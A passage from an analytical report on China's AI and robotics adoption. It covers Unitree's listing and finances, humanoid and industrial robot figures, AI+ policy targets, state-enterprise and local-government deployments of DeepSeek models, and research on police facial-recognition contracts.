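The state also gave Unitree publicity that few start-ups could have bought. The company's robots danced on state television's Spring Festival Gala in 2025, and weeks later its founder, Wang Xingxing, sat in the front row at Xi Jinping's symposium for private companies.

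The Shanghai exchange accepted Unitree's application on 20 March 2026, and the company began trading on the STAR Market on 19 August. The offer price of 150.80 yuan valued Unitree at about 61 billion yuan, almost five times its value 14 months earlier. The shares reached 1,100 yuan on the first day and fell to 404 by 15 October, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%* (2026). At first, investors could trade only 7.4 percent of the shares, so these prices are a poor guide to the company's worth. Existing shareholders had to keep their shares for at least 12 months, so the state funds have not yet been able to take their large paper profit.

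| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First nine months of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (million yuan) | 159 | 393 | 1,699 | 1,817 |
| Net profit (million yuan) | −11 | 95 | 278 | 387 |
| Humanoids shipped | 9 | 537 | 5,511 | |

Unitree's net profit rose 271 percent from a year earlier in the first nine months of 2026, mainly because a large one-off payment in shares had reduced the 2025 figure. Excluding unusual items, profit fell 19 percent to 349 million yuan, in large part because research spending nearly tripled as the company hired staff and paid for models and computing power. Selling costs also tripled, to about 230 million yuan, and the company held 1.02 billion yuan of inventory at the end of September, according to 日照新闻网's *宇树上市后首份财报！净利润增长271%* (2026). That is a lot of inventory for a company with nine-month revenue of 1.8 billion yuan, even a growing one.

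Unitree is planning factories that could make 75,000 humanoids a year, over 14 times its 2025 sales. Foreign demand may help less than it once did. In July 2026 American regulators barred new models of foreign-made advanced robots from the US market without an exemption, though Unitree can keep selling its existing models there.

### How many robots, and who buys them

Nobody has a reliable count of humanoid shipments. The industry committee that says China has a complete supply chain put the country's shipments at more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026, or 97 percent of the world total. Another Chinese industry group counted over 30,000. Counterpoint Research counted about 22,000 worldwide and Smart Analytics Global 19,100, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). An earlier report put China's shipments at about 14,400 for all of 2025, but 廖 warns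 that it may have used a different method.

A company can build a robot, ship it and record the sale at different times. Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and recorded 5,215 as sold. The numbers built and sold differ by less than 10 percent, so timing alone cannot explain why one total is twice another. Some counts may include robots on wheels or machines that makers lend to their own partners.

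Even by the low counts, shipments grew very fast, but most of the growth came from a few companies. AgiBot and Unitree accounted for about three-quarters of shipments. On Counterpoint's total, that leaves roughly 5,500 robots. If about 150 other manufacturers made those, they shipped an average of about 37 each in six months.

The best information on customers comes from Unitree's prospectus, which covers the first nine months of 2025. Sina gives the main categories, and the split within industrial use follows from the company's estimate that tours brought in 50 to 70 percent of it:

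| Use of Unitree's humanoids | Share of humanoid revenue |
|---|---|
| Research and education | 73.6 percent |
| Commercial and consumer use, such as shows | 17.4 percent |
| Company receptions and guided tours | About 4.5 to 6.3 percent |
| Manufacturing and inspection | About 2.7 to 4.5 percent |

Manufacturing and inspection brought in only 15.7 million yuan. At Unitree's average 2025 price of about 167,600 yuan, that would buy 94 robots.

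The categories do not separately identify two important kinds of customer, rental firms and state buyers. Rental firms hire out robots for weddings, shop openings and other events, and Unitree told investors that falling demand for rentals could lead to a price war. Many Chinese universities and research institutes are public, so part of the largest category is probably state demand. But Unitree also sells to foreign laboratories and private technology companies, and its accounts do not separate these sales from sales to Chinese public institutions.

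Unitree's humanoids sold for an average of 593,400 yuan in 2023, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*. The average fell about 72 percent by 2025, mostly because customers bought the smaller G1 instead of the earlier H1. The price of the basic G1 fell only 14 percent, from 99,000 to 85,000 yuan. Unitree's average cost of making a humanoid fell 15 percent, to 62,200 yuan.

### Robots against workers and industrial machines

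Wang Xingxing told the World Robot Conference in August 2026 that Unitree was not widely promoting its robots for factory work because they were still less efficient than people. Success rates can approach 100 percent with enough data and training for one fixed setting, but they drop sharply when the object or the surroundings change, according to 证券时报's *大跌超16%，王兴兴，最新发声* (2026).

Companies selling humanoids to factories must compete with ordinary industrial robots, which are bolted to the floor, don't need to balance, and already work well in fixed settings. Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee at MIIT, said humanoids struggle to outperform industrial robots in factories (Global Times' *Unitree Robotics shares plunge 18% on 2nd trading day* (2026)). Humanoids should have the advantage when the work keeps changing, but their success rate falls under those conditions.

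Michael Tam, UBTECH's chief brand officer, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the company's Walker S2 humanoid robot was 30 to 50 percent as productive as a human worker, and only in certain tasks such as stacking boxes and checking quality. UBTECH hoped to reach 80 percent by 2027.

A rough calculation from those figures suggests that a factory would lose money on a humanoid robot even before repairs. UBTECH's revenue per full-size humanoid was about 760,000 yuan in 2025, including services. If the robot lasts five years, it costs the factory 152,000 yuan a year. A robot that works two shifts at 40 percent of human speed replaces 0.8 of a worker, which saves 80,000 yuan a year if a worker costs 100,000. The factory would break even if the price fell to 400,000 yuan, or if the robot's speed rose to 76 percent of a worker's.

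Reliability could change the result as much as speed. A robot that moves a part every 20 seconds makes 1,440 moves in an eight-hour shift. If 99 percent succeed, someone has to deal with about 14 failures. That may be fine for stacking boxes but not on a car assembly line, where each failure could stop the work of dozens of people. Makers have published little about how often their robots fail over months of real work, so the industry committee's claim that humanoids are now routinely deployed at scale relies heavily on shipment figures.

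Wang Xingxing has become more cautious about when the industry's breakthrough will come. In 2025 Wang expected it within five years. A year later Wang gave a range of two to ten years, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Wang's proposed test is whether a robot can complete about 80 percent of tasks in 80 percent of unfamiliar places, with only spoken or written instructions.

### The NDRC's warning

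On 27 November 2025 Li Chao, a spokesperson for the NDRC, warned that very similar humanoids could flood the market and squeeze out research. Li said there were more than 150 manufacturers, over half of which were start-ups or had come from other industries. The commission promised rules for entering and leaving the market, support for core technologies, and shared facilities for training and testing.

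The warning was unusually direct for an industry that the government was promoting, but the boom continued. Four months later the Five-Year Plan raised embodied AI's status. Regulators let Unitree list in August, and other makers, including Leju, were seeking listings. The NDRC has told local governments to follow local conditions and avoid duplicate investment, but Leia Wang reports that many in the industry doubt the state will seriously try to limit overcapacity.

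Promoting the sector can be consistent with warning about duplication, because a listing can give strong companies the money to outlast weak ones. Unitree planned to spend about 2 billion yuan of its proceeds on models for the robot's brain. But every other founder and city fund also saw from the first-day surge in its share price how much a humanoid company might be worth, and few of them seem likely to leave the market after that.

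### What early state demand can buy

Supporters of public purchases argue, reasonably, that factories will not order robots until they are good and cheap, but companies need orders to make them so. Public buyers can break this deadlock, as they helped to do with electric buses and taxis, and the revenue lets companies spend more on research.

The main obstacle for humanoids is now software that copes poorly with change, rather than the robot's body. Unitree already earns a gross margin of about 60 percent on its main business, so it could cut prices considerably without a subsidy. A public contract that puts robots in a working warehouse, records every failure and shares the data could help improve the software more than a contract for robots that greet visitors in a government lobby, which mostly adds to sales.

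Purchases by data-collection centres are the hardest to judge. A city that buys 100 robots to record movements may be making a sensible investment in research, but the manufacturer reports it as a sale. If many cities do this, shipments can rise for years even if no factory finds the robots worth their price. Repeat orders from private factories paying full price would be much better evidence of demand, and neither Unitree nor UBTECH has yet reported many such orders.

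## AI and automation in factories and state-owned enterprises

Chinese factories already buy robots in very large numbers, but hardly any are humanoids. They installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the International Federation of Robotics' summary of its yearly count. Unitree, the leading humanoid maker, shipped 5,511 humanoids that year.

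China's factory robot installations in 2025 were 20 percent higher than in 2024 and made up 59 percent of installations worldwide. IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025) counted 2,027,000 robots working in Chinese factories at the end of 2024. Adding the 2025 installations gives an upper limit of about 2.38 million, because factories also scrapped some old robots. The world total was 5 million.

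Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) gives the main buyers:

| Industry | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical and electronics | 96,400 | +16 percent |
| Cars | 78,900 | +38 percent |
| Metal and machinery | 78,700 | +44 percent |
| All others | About 100,000 | Almost none |

The last row, derived from the totals, shows that nearly all the growth came from three industries. Food and drink companies installed 37 percent fewer robots than in 2024, and textile companies 92 percent fewer, according to *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (Popa, 2026).

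China also has far more factory workers than any other robot-buying country. The IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas* reports that China had 166 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2024, ranking it 22nd in the world, compared with 1,220 in South Korea, 449 in Germany and 307 in the United States. The IFR had earlier published higher figures for China. In *China’s Robot Density is Overstated*, ameliakmichael checked such figures by dividing the number of robots by the density to find the implied workforce. The same calculation for 2024 gives about 122 million Chinese manufacturing workers.

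The federation's president, Jane Heffner, credits a national robotics strategy that began ten years ago. Heffner is also a vice president at Teradyne Robotics, and the federation represents robot makers, who benefit when governments support their industry. The strategy may well have helped, but booming car production would have raised orders anyway. Chinese robot makers' share of their home market fell from 57 to 55 percent in 2025 because foreign suppliers grew faster. Beijing's push for self-reliance has therefore not stopped factories from buying foreign robots.

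Most of these machines need little modern AI. An engineer programs a welding arm to follow one path, and the arm repeats it thousands of times a day. Modern AI is for tasks that require interpretation, such as finding a scratched part in a camera image or making sense of a mechanic's description of a strange noise. The 15th Five-Year Plan aims to turn China's AI research towards physical uses, with robots as main drivers of growth, according to IFR's *China Makes “AI-Powered Robots” Core of National Strategy*. But the plan dates from March 2026, after factories had installed these robots. The robot boom is therefore good evidence of automation but poor evidence that the AI+ initiative is working, especially since the initiative's action plan came out only in August 2025.

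### What the AI+ targets count

The State Council (2025) completed that action plan on 21 August and published it five days later. The plan covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. In industry, the State Council wants companies to use AI in design, testing, production, service and daily operations, and it has the same goal for farming and services.

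The plan's main target is a "penetration rate" for new-generation smart devices and AI agents of above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. The target does not specify what the percentage is a share of. The plan's examples of smart devices include phones, computers, cars, home appliances and wearables as well as robots, so ordinary phone upgrades could account for much of the increase.

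In a company with 100 employees and ten production lines, 80 employees might carry an AI-capable phone, 20 might use an agent every week, and one line might have an AI inspection system. The company's penetration rate could be 80, 20 or 10 percent, depending on which is counted. The NDRC's figure of more than 80 percent in key industries is already above the 2027 target, but the two seem unlikely to measure the same thing.

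MIIT and seven other bodies, including the NDRC and SASAC, made the goals for factories more specific in January 2026. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) sets these targets for 2027:

| Item | Target |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models in deep use in manufacturing | 3 to 5 |
| High-level industrial AI agents | 1,000 |
| High-quality industrial datasets | 100 |
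| Typical uses to spread across industry | 500 |
| Benchmark companies | 1,000 |

Officials can count all of these without checking whether factories make better products or waste less energy. The targets are also modest relative to the size of Chinese manufacturing. If each benchmark company employed 10,000 people, a generous assumption, together they would employ about 8 percent of the manufacturing workforce. The plan also promises a system for monitoring and evaluating how companies use AI, which could eventually produce more useful figures.

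An appendix on individual industries is more practical. For cement, it recommends models that control the kiln and predict the strength of clinker, the material that mills grind into cement. A standard strength test takes 28 days, but a model trained on past tests could estimate the result from the raw materials and kiln temperature, so operators could correct the next batch the same day. For steel, the appendix suggests using AI to trace defects and schedule production. A small specialised model may do either job better than a chatbot, and the plan recommends using large and small models together.

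The appendix also covers food and textiles, the two industries where robot orders fell sharply in 2025. Companies with weak demand for their products or thin profits may still not buy robots, even if a ministry's plan includes their industry.

### How a plan reaches a factory

MIIT cannot simply order a private company, such as a bearing maker, to buy AI, so the manufacturing plan relies on advice, subsidies and publicity. Experts visit companies and industrial parks under an MIIT campaign. Other specialists assess how far each company has automated and digitised its work, and a service provider then adapts a model to the company's data. The plan encourages local governments to cover part of the cost with vouchers for computing or for using finished models.

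The provider may install an "all-in-one machine", a server with a Chinese AI model preinstalled. The plan also calls for wider use of existing support for the first buyers of a new machine, material or piece of software. National pilot bases are supposed to turn successful trials into packages that other companies in the industry can copy. If the project goes well, the bearing maker might move up a level in the official "smart factory" grading or become one of the 1,000 benchmark companies, which would be good publicity with customers and local officials.

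A steelmaker owned by the central government receives something much closer to an order. SASAC, which signed the manufacturing plan, also supervises the steelmaker's managers. It has held a special meeting on AI+ at the start of each of the past three years. At the 2026 meeting, on 10 February, its chairman, Zhang Yuzhuo, told central state-owned enterprises to act as key providers of AI computing infrastructure and to promote AI across sectors, according to *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (Ren, 2026). SASAC also asked for uses of AI that fit each enterprise's main business and work reliably enough for large-scale adoption.

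In September SASAC published its five-year plan for these enterprises. Yicai's *央企“十五五”重头戏详解* (2026) reported that the plan has 80 indicators of physical output and 106 actions to develop particular industries. SASAC intends to track each goal through an annual plan, a specific project and an evaluation. The steelmaker's managers therefore have to show SASAC a project, while the bearing maker can decline the voucher and spend its money on a better grinding machine.

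The enterprises have responded quickly. By January 2026 they had developed more than 1,000 uses of AI, according to SASAC figures in Zhong's *Central SOEs key engines of 'AI Plus' industrial push* (2026). China Southern Power Grid predicts equipment faults, the train maker CRRC has built models for its industry, and state-owned carmakers are testing intelligent robots on factory floors. If a "use" can be as small as one fault-prediction program, the number is a poor measure of how much of the companies' work has changed. Other ministries set similar goals. MIIT's guidelines for telecoms, for example, call for more than 30 "high-value application scenarios" by 2028, according to Global Times' *China’s top industry regulator issues guidelines to chart AI and digital infrastructure* (2026).

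### Judging a deployment

In July 2026 the technology subsidiary of SDIC, a central state-owned investment group, deployed 100 security robots in industrial parks, schools, office buildings and docks. Two months later it started producing 1,000 more. An SDIC manager told Yicai that security work suits the robots because the job is well defined and demand is steady.

SDIC's account gives the number of robots and the kinds of site, but not what each robot cost, how many patrols it completed, how many intruders it missed or whether any guards lost their jobs. SDIC also produced the robots it is making claims about. Two months of trials may have revealed the worst faults, but they could not show how well the robots work in winter or how often they need repairs.

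Performance figures are available for some deployments. SASAC says that a system for coordinating electricity use with computing work has cut power costs for computing by up to 30 percent. That figure is the best case, and SASAC supervises the companies it was reporting on.

A factory would need more than a single percentage to know whether AI was worth buying. Imagine a plant that makes 10 million parts a year, of which 1 percent are defective. Ten human inspectors catch 90 percent of the defects and almost never reject a good part. The plant then buys an AI inspection system for 2 million yuan, which lasts four years and catches 98 percent of the defects, but also rejects 1 percent of the good parts. All these figures are assumptions:

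| Yearly effect | Calculation | Gain or loss (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer defects reach customers | 8,000 parts × 100 yuan in returns and repairs | +800,000 |
| Six fewer inspectors | 6 × 100,000 yuan | +600,000 |
| Good parts scrapped by mistake | 99,000 parts × 5 yuan | −495,000 |
| Cost of the system | 2 million yuan ÷ 4 years | −500,000 |
| Net result | | +405,000 |

If the system rejected 2 percent of good parts instead of 1 percent, scrap would cost 990,000 yuan and the plant would lose 90,000 yuan a year. The supplier could still truthfully advertise that its system catches 98 percent of defects. The plant could keep a few more inspectors to recheck rejected parts, but it would then save less on wages. Someone other than the supplier should collect these figures, starting several months before installation, because product quality can also change with new materials or better maintenance.

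### State enterprises as early customers

Central state-owned enterprises could be good early customers for AI companies. Together they had more than 95 trillion yuan in assets in 2025 and spent 1.1 trillion yuan on research and development. State Grid alone plans to invest up to 4 trillion yuan between 2026 and 2030, some of it in digital and AI systems. One contract with a customer that size could allow a young company to hire engineers and improve its product.

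The data may be worth even more than the contract. A model that predicts transformer failures needs records of many failures, and few organisations besides grid companies have them. Beijing News's *国务院国资委答新京报贝壳财经* (2026) reported SASAC's statement that four data-sharing groups of central enterprises, covering energy, transport, low-carbon technology and finance, have collected more than 1,000 high-quality datasets. In July 2026 SASAC promised to open more uses of AI to companies in the enterprises' supply chains, according to Yicai's *国务院国资委发布2026央企人工智能战略性高价值场景等系列成果* (2026). Xinhua's *China's central SOEs launch embodied intelligence consortium* (2026) reported that central enterprises had also formed a group to develop embodied AI with private companies, universities and research institutes.

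But much of this business may stay within the state sector. SASAC's planning director, Dai Xi, said central enterprises had built more than 100 industry models in a system based on Xingchen and Jiutian, two general models that state telecoms carriers developed themselves. A carrier's model may be good enough for sorting maintenance reports, and a state-owned customer may trust a carrier with its data more than it trusts a private developer. Each contract that goes to a carrier leaves less work for private developers such as DeepSeek or Alibaba, whose general models are better known and more widely used.

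SASAC's instructions also encourage managers to buy AI whether or not they need it. When Zhang told the enterprises in February to cultivate uses of AI, he also told them to raise their "political stance". A manager who spends 5 million yuan on a chatbot that few employees use can report a completed project under AI+, while one who studies the options and decides that the plant needs new valves has nothing to report. The steady growth in the number of official "scenarios" could reflect either useful adoption or purchases made to have something to report.

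State enterprises' weak use of the cloud is the strongest sign that they keep separate systems. In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer cites figures from CAICT, a state-backed research institute, that put China's cloud utilisation rate at about 28 percent, compared with about 60 percent in the United States. Schaefer attributes the gap to state-owned enterprises and government agencies, which for years installed systems on their own premises by default. As a result, many small data centres compete for scarce AI chips and use them less efficiently than a large cloud company would.

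For example, if ten enterprises each bought a server with eight chips and used it 20 percent of the time, they would own 80 chips to do the work of 16 fully used ones. A cloud company running its chips 60 percent of the time could do the same work with 27, leaving 53 for other users.

The cloud figures cover all computing, not just AI, and include private companies in both countries, so they are consistent with Schaefer's explanation but cannot prove it. Some factories also have good reasons to keep computing on site. Factory control systems need computing power nearby, and a defence supplier may not want its designs on anyone else's servers. These reasons are much weaker for office tasks such as summarising meeting notes.

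Beijing's policies promote both large cloud platforms and small, separate systems. The 15th Five-Year Plan calls for developing public cloud services, which Schaefer sees as an attempt to move organisations onto large platforms. The manufacturing plan also supports industrial cloud computing, but it promotes all-in-one machines as well, which add to the number of separate systems.

SASAC's new way of judging enterprises, which gives more weight to value added and less to revenue, could unintentionally add to the problem. Value added is roughly a company's sales minus its purchases from other companies, so spending 100 million yuan on a cloud service reduces it by 100 million. If the company spends the money on its own engineers and servers instead, most of the cost does not reduce value added, because wages and depreciation count as part of it. SASAC also measures "economic value added",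 which deducts the cost of the capital a company uses and so discourages unnecessary servers. Which effect is stronger will depend on how much weight each measure gets.

State enterprises seem more valuable to AI companies as a source of data and difficult technical problems than as proof that customers want AI. Their orders would be stronger evidence of demand if SASAC published the results of cancelled projects along with its lists of successes, since a list of 100 benchmark uses will look good however the other projects turned out.

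### Factory jobs

In its AI+ plan, the State Council expects AI to create jobs as well as change existing ones. It wants companies to use agents first where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous. It also calls for training, AI tools that assess risks to employment, and more investment in fields that could create many jobs. Dai Xi promised that SASAC would help protect employment and improve how income is shared. The plan and Dai's promise are statements of intent and give no figures for jobs created, lost or protected.

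If every robot installed in 2025 replaced three workers, which is only an assumption, about 1.06 million jobs would be lost, or 0.9 percent of the 122 million manufacturing workers implied by the federation's figures. The net effect could be much smaller because some new robots replaced old ones, others went into new plants, and a factory that cuts its costs may sell more and hire people for other tasks. The effect could be proportionally larger in a single town where one employer automates several production lines at the same time.

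The federation expects China's robot market to grow by an average of 5 to 10 percent a year until 2029, partly because an ageing population is making workers harder to find. A factory that uses a robot to fill a vacancy does not have to dismiss anyone. However, a national labour shortage does not help a 50-year-old welder whose skills no longer match the vacancies nearby.

State enterprises may respond differently from private ones because SASAC wants them to automate but also expects them to support employment. A state-owned steelmaker might move surplus inspectors to other work or wait for them to retire. The plant in the inspection example would then not save the expected 600,000 yuan a year on wages, at least for several years, and its annual gain of 405,000 yuan would become a loss of 195,000 yuan.

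## AI in government offices and public services

Government offices can adopt a language model much faster than factories can rebuild a production line. Within two months of R1's release in January 2025, 72 provincial and city governments had deployed DeepSeek's models, according to a Chinese think tank's count cited in Thome's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (2025). The central government had not yet announced whether it would use them in its own offices.

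Shenzhen moved especially fast. In early February its Longgang district connected R1 to the computer systems of more than 20,000 civil servants, according to the city's official website, Shenzhen Government Online. R1 is an open-weight model, so a district could install it without a contract with DeepSeek. National leaders were also encouraging local governments to adopt AI faster, according to Singer and Sheehan, and officials hoping for promotion had good reason to adopt it early. But an office can install a model in days and then ignore it, so the count of 72 governments is weak evidence of how much officials used the models.

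### What the systems do

Most early systems answered questions and handled paperwork. Guangzhou uses R1 and V3 to explain policies to the public, deal with hotline requests and improve office work, according to Macao News' *Greater Bay Area cities take the lead in adopting DeepSeek* (2025). Thome describes an "AI civil servant" in Beijing that helps businesses register and fill in forms at any hour. Guiyang, the capital of Guizhou, added AI to its 12345 hotline for complaints and non-emergency requests, and to its emergency dispatch system, where the AI can suggest first aid.

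When a resident asks such a system about pensions, the software usually searches a database of official documents first. The model then writes an answer from the most relevant passages. This makes invented answers less likely, but the search may still return an outdated rule, or the model may misread the current one. For a complaint, the model picks a category and suggests which department should handle it. A mistake there may delay the resident by a few days, while bad first-aid advice could kill someone.

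Shenzhen has more ambitious plans. Its list of government uses for AI includes a service that would give online legal advice day and night to about 500,000 people involved in labour disputes, find similar cases and draft arbitration documents. A companion tool would help officials monitor hearings and spot risky cases. The city wants the two to work together, so a worker who asks for advice might also be helping officials track the dispute. Another system would read hospital bills and flag treatment unrelated to a workplace injury, so that the insurance fund does not pay for it.

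Shenzhen's courts have an AI system that covers 95 percent of civil, commercial and administrative cases, according to Shenzhen Government Online. "Covers" could mean that the system finds precedents for a judge or that it drafts most of the judgment.

### Futian's AI employees

Shenzhen's Futian district introduced 70 "AI employees" in mid-February 2025. They support 240 tasks in 11 categories, including document processing, emergency management and attracting investment, according to Human Resources Online's *Shenzhen Futian launches its first cohort of 70 DeepSeek-powered AI ‘employees’*. The number 70 is mostly a matter of presentation, because all of them use DeepSeek's R1 model, probably with different instructions and documents for each job.

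Shenzhen's Futian district runs the full-size DeepSeek R1 on Chinese-made computing hardware, according to Global Times' *Shenzhen Futian launches DeepSeek-based AI employees* (2025). R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each. Even Huawei's newer 950PR chip has only 128 gigabytes of memory, so a district would need at least six of them to hold the model, however few people used it.

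Futian's best-known performance figure became more impressive as the media repeated it. Global Times reported an accuracy of over 95 percent in correcting the format of documents. Human Resources Online reported an error rate below 5 percent for the AI employees in general. People's Daily's *AI technology boosts efficiency of government services in China* (2025) applied the 95 percent to document processing, and added that processing times had fallen by up to 90 percent. The original figure covers only formatting, where a clerk can easily fix mistakes. A 5 percent error rate in decisions on applications would be a serious problem.

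Futian district released AI Intelligent Employee 2.0 on 6 March 2026. *Futian unveils AI Intelligent Employee 2.0* (Wei, 2026) reports that the earlier version answered questions, while the new agents carry out tasks by splitting a job into steps, scheduling them and correcting some of their own errors. Shenzhen Aquaintelling Technology supplies the agents, which it adapted from the open-source agent OpenClaw, according to China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026).

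A business that wants to change a health permit, for example, submits its documents online. Staff used to check them by hand, which could take a full working day. The agent now downloads and reviews seven types of document and gives staff an opinion within minutes. Sorting the district's complaints and analysing their causes used to take staff up to a month, and the agent now does this after a single command. These are the best results the district and its supplier chose to publicise, a week after the launch, and they did not publish how often the agent approves a permit it should have questioned.

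Each AI employee has a human guardian in the department that uses it, who supervises its work and is responsible for its mistakes. This rule is sensible, but it reduces the time saved. If a clerk needs 30 minutes to check an application and the AI employee needs three, a careful guardian might still spend 15 minutes rereading the documents, so the office would save half the clerk's time rather than 90 percent. A guardian who skips the rereading is still responsible for any errors.

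No contract price for either version appears to be public. In August 2026 Shanghai's Jing'an district invited companies of any size to bid for a business-services platform with a budget of 1.44 million yuan, which gives a rough idea of what a local platform can cost. Companies had eight days to collect the tender documents and until 31 August to submit offers. The invitation does not specify a language model, though, so the price of a system like Futian's could be quite different.

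### The October 2025 guidelines

Eight months after Shenzhen's launches, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and the NDRC jointly issued national rules, the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025). The guidelines suggest 13 uses, including answering questions, drafting documents, predicting disasters, finding leads for law enforcement and detecting "anomalous behavior" on video.

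| Issue | What the guidelines ask for |
|---|---|
| Shared computing power | Provinces and some central bodies may install chips and models centrally and serve the offices below them |
| Duplicate systems | Counties and lower levels should "in principle" use the higher government's models instead of building their own |
| Choice of model | For common tasks, only market-tested models registered with the regulator |
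| Human responsibility | AI only assists staff; offices must define who is responsible for security and review answers to the public |
| Data security | No state secrets, work secrets or sensitive information in unclassified models |
| Payment | Companies may build and run systems, with fees that depend on use |

The rule against duplicate systems would have applied to the early adopters Futian and Longgang, which are districts and so rank at county level. Both installed R1 themselves. Futian released version 2.0 of its system five months after the guidelines appeared. That version runs on the government's existing network and cloud, so it may comply in part, and the rule applies only "in principle", which leaves room for exceptions. The guidelines set no deadline for closing duplicate systems and no penalty for building new ones.

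Offices that serve the public must have a review process, but they can choose among measures that include manual checks, automatic monitoring and comparing the answers of several models. A chatbot could therefore answer a resident without any official reading the reply first. The secrecy rules are stricter. They cover the risk that harmless pieces of information become sensitive when combined, which is hard for an individual clerk to judge.

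The Cyberspace Administration of China also warns offices against "digital formalism", or using technology for show. It tells them to avoid chasing new concepts, building redundant or ineffective systems, leaving systems unmanaged after they are built, and forcing staff to use them. This is the clearest official criticism of the rush to adopt DeepSeek. The agency does not name any office or say how many systems go unused, and no national audit of them appears to be public. The guidelines require offices to keep logs, so an inspector should be able to check fairly easily how many people still used a system six months after its launch.

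### What police data did for facial-recognition companies

A government contract can give an AI company data as well as money. In August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang hired a company to build a facial-recognition system that could store at least 30 million images, roughly the number of people in the province. A company can train an algorithm on police video and then use the data or the algorithm in a product for shops. The government work may also take engineers away from commercial products, so overall it could either help or hinder their development.

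Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, tested which effect was stronger. They identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies and searched almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for the companies' names. To measure innovation, they counted the new software and major upgrades that each company registered with MIIT. They used a language-processing model to classify these products as commercial, government or general.

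The study had no direct measure of how much data each company received, so it used the number of cameras as a stand-in. It counted a contract as "data-rich" if the police department was in a prefecture (usually a city and its surrounding area) with more high-resolution cameras per person than the median. Among companies whose first government contract came from the police, 387 had a data-rich contract and 532 had a data-scarce one.

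A simple comparison of companies with and without contracts would be misleading, because the police may pick companies that were already growing. Beraja and colleagues instead compared the growth of the two groups after their first contracts. In simplified form, their equation is:

products so far = company effect + period effect + β₂ + β₁ × (1 if data-rich, otherwise 0)

The company effect removes lasting differences between companies, and the period effect removes changes that affected all of them. β₂ is the change around a data-scarce contract, and β₁ is the extra change around a data-rich one. They estimated both separately for each half-year before and after the contract. Three years after it, the results were:

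| First police contract | Extra commercial products | Extra government products |
|---|---|---|
| Data-scarce | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Data-rich | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| Difference (β₁) | 1.9 | 2.9 |

The differences equal 20.2 percent of earlier commercial output and 51.9 percent of earlier government output. The reported standard error gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.8 to 2.9 for the commercial difference. Eighteen months after the contract, the difference was still only about 0.5 products and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

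Companies with data-rich contracts were older and better funded, which might have explained their success, so Beraja and colleagues controlled for company age, funding and earlier output. The result held, and the two groups had similar trends before their contracts. The result also held without contracts from Beijing and Shanghai, and without contracts from a company's home province, where political connections might help most.

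The study's measurements are its weaker part, because the model that sorted products by customer was right only 72 percent of the time, and a registered product may be useless or never sell. Random sorting mistakes, though, would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one. The study provides good evidence that police data helped these companies produce more commercial software, but much weaker evidence that the software was better.

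### Unrest, police purchases and innovation

How much facial recognition police buy depends partly on politics. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used a database of news reports to find 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They checked whether the police in each prefecture bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after these events.

A rise of one standard deviation in unrest preceded a rise of about 0.20 standard deviations in purchases. That means 18 more events in a quarter were followed by roughly 0.7 more contracts, compared with an average of 1.7. Purchases rose mostly after the unrest rather than before it.

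Something else, such as a local economic slump, could have caused both the unrest and the purchases. The study therefore used weather to predict unrest, since a thunderstorm may keep protesters at home but gives the police no obvious reason to buy software. When it counted only the unrest predicted by weather and by unrest elsewhere in China on the same day, the estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38. This estimate is not very stable, because the method splits the data at random. Across 100 splits, the median was 0.24, close to the simpler estimate.

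The purchases also seem to have reduced unrest. Weather that usually encourages unrest had about a quarter less effect where the police had bought one standard deviation more AI. Cameras without AI made no clear difference, and neither did AI that banks, hospitals and schools had bought. Police departments that bought AI went on to hire fewer officers, and more of the recruits had desk jobs.

Beraja and colleagues studied innovation at companies whose first police contract came from a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Two years later, these companies had produced about ten more products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent. About five of the ten were commercial. The companies were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies with other government contracts from prefectures with similar unrest, which is a large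 difference because few companies in the industry export.

Police contracts brought 5.5 more commercial products than those other government contracts. Controlling for company size and contract value reduced the difference to 2.0, which was not statistically significant. The paper argues that these controls may remove part of the real effect, because money is one way a contract helps a company. An estimate based on predicted unrest, with the same controls, was 1.6 and statistically significant. A positive effect is therefore likely, but it could be much smaller than 5.5 products.

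*AI-tocracy* also does not independently confirm the earlier study, since both use the same list of companies and the same contract database. It found no sign that companies without contracts produced less, but it covered only facial recognition, so its data could not show whether police demand drew engineers away from language research. *Data-intensive innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2021), a previous version of the earlier study, included a theoretical model in which demand from surveillance states can promote growth while distorting the direction of innovation. China's companies did lead in facial recognition and were then unprepared for ChatGPT, but one episode is not enough to show that the first caused the second.

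### Why language models are different

Police departments have video of the same faces from many angles, which facial-recognition companies need and can hardly get elsewhere. Language models, by contrast, learn mainly from text, most of which is available without a government contract. If a large city gave a developer 10 million complaints of 500 tokens each, they would total 5 billion tokens, or about 0.03 percent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3.

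When a district runs R1 on its own network, residents' questions stay there, and DeepSeek, the model's developer, gets neither data nor payment. The money goes to hardware makers and to companies such as Aquaintelling that adapt the model. The 2025 guidelines make sharing data harder by keeping sensitive information out of unclassified models. Government offices also adopted R1 only after it had succeeded, whereas police departments were buying facial recognition while that industry was young.

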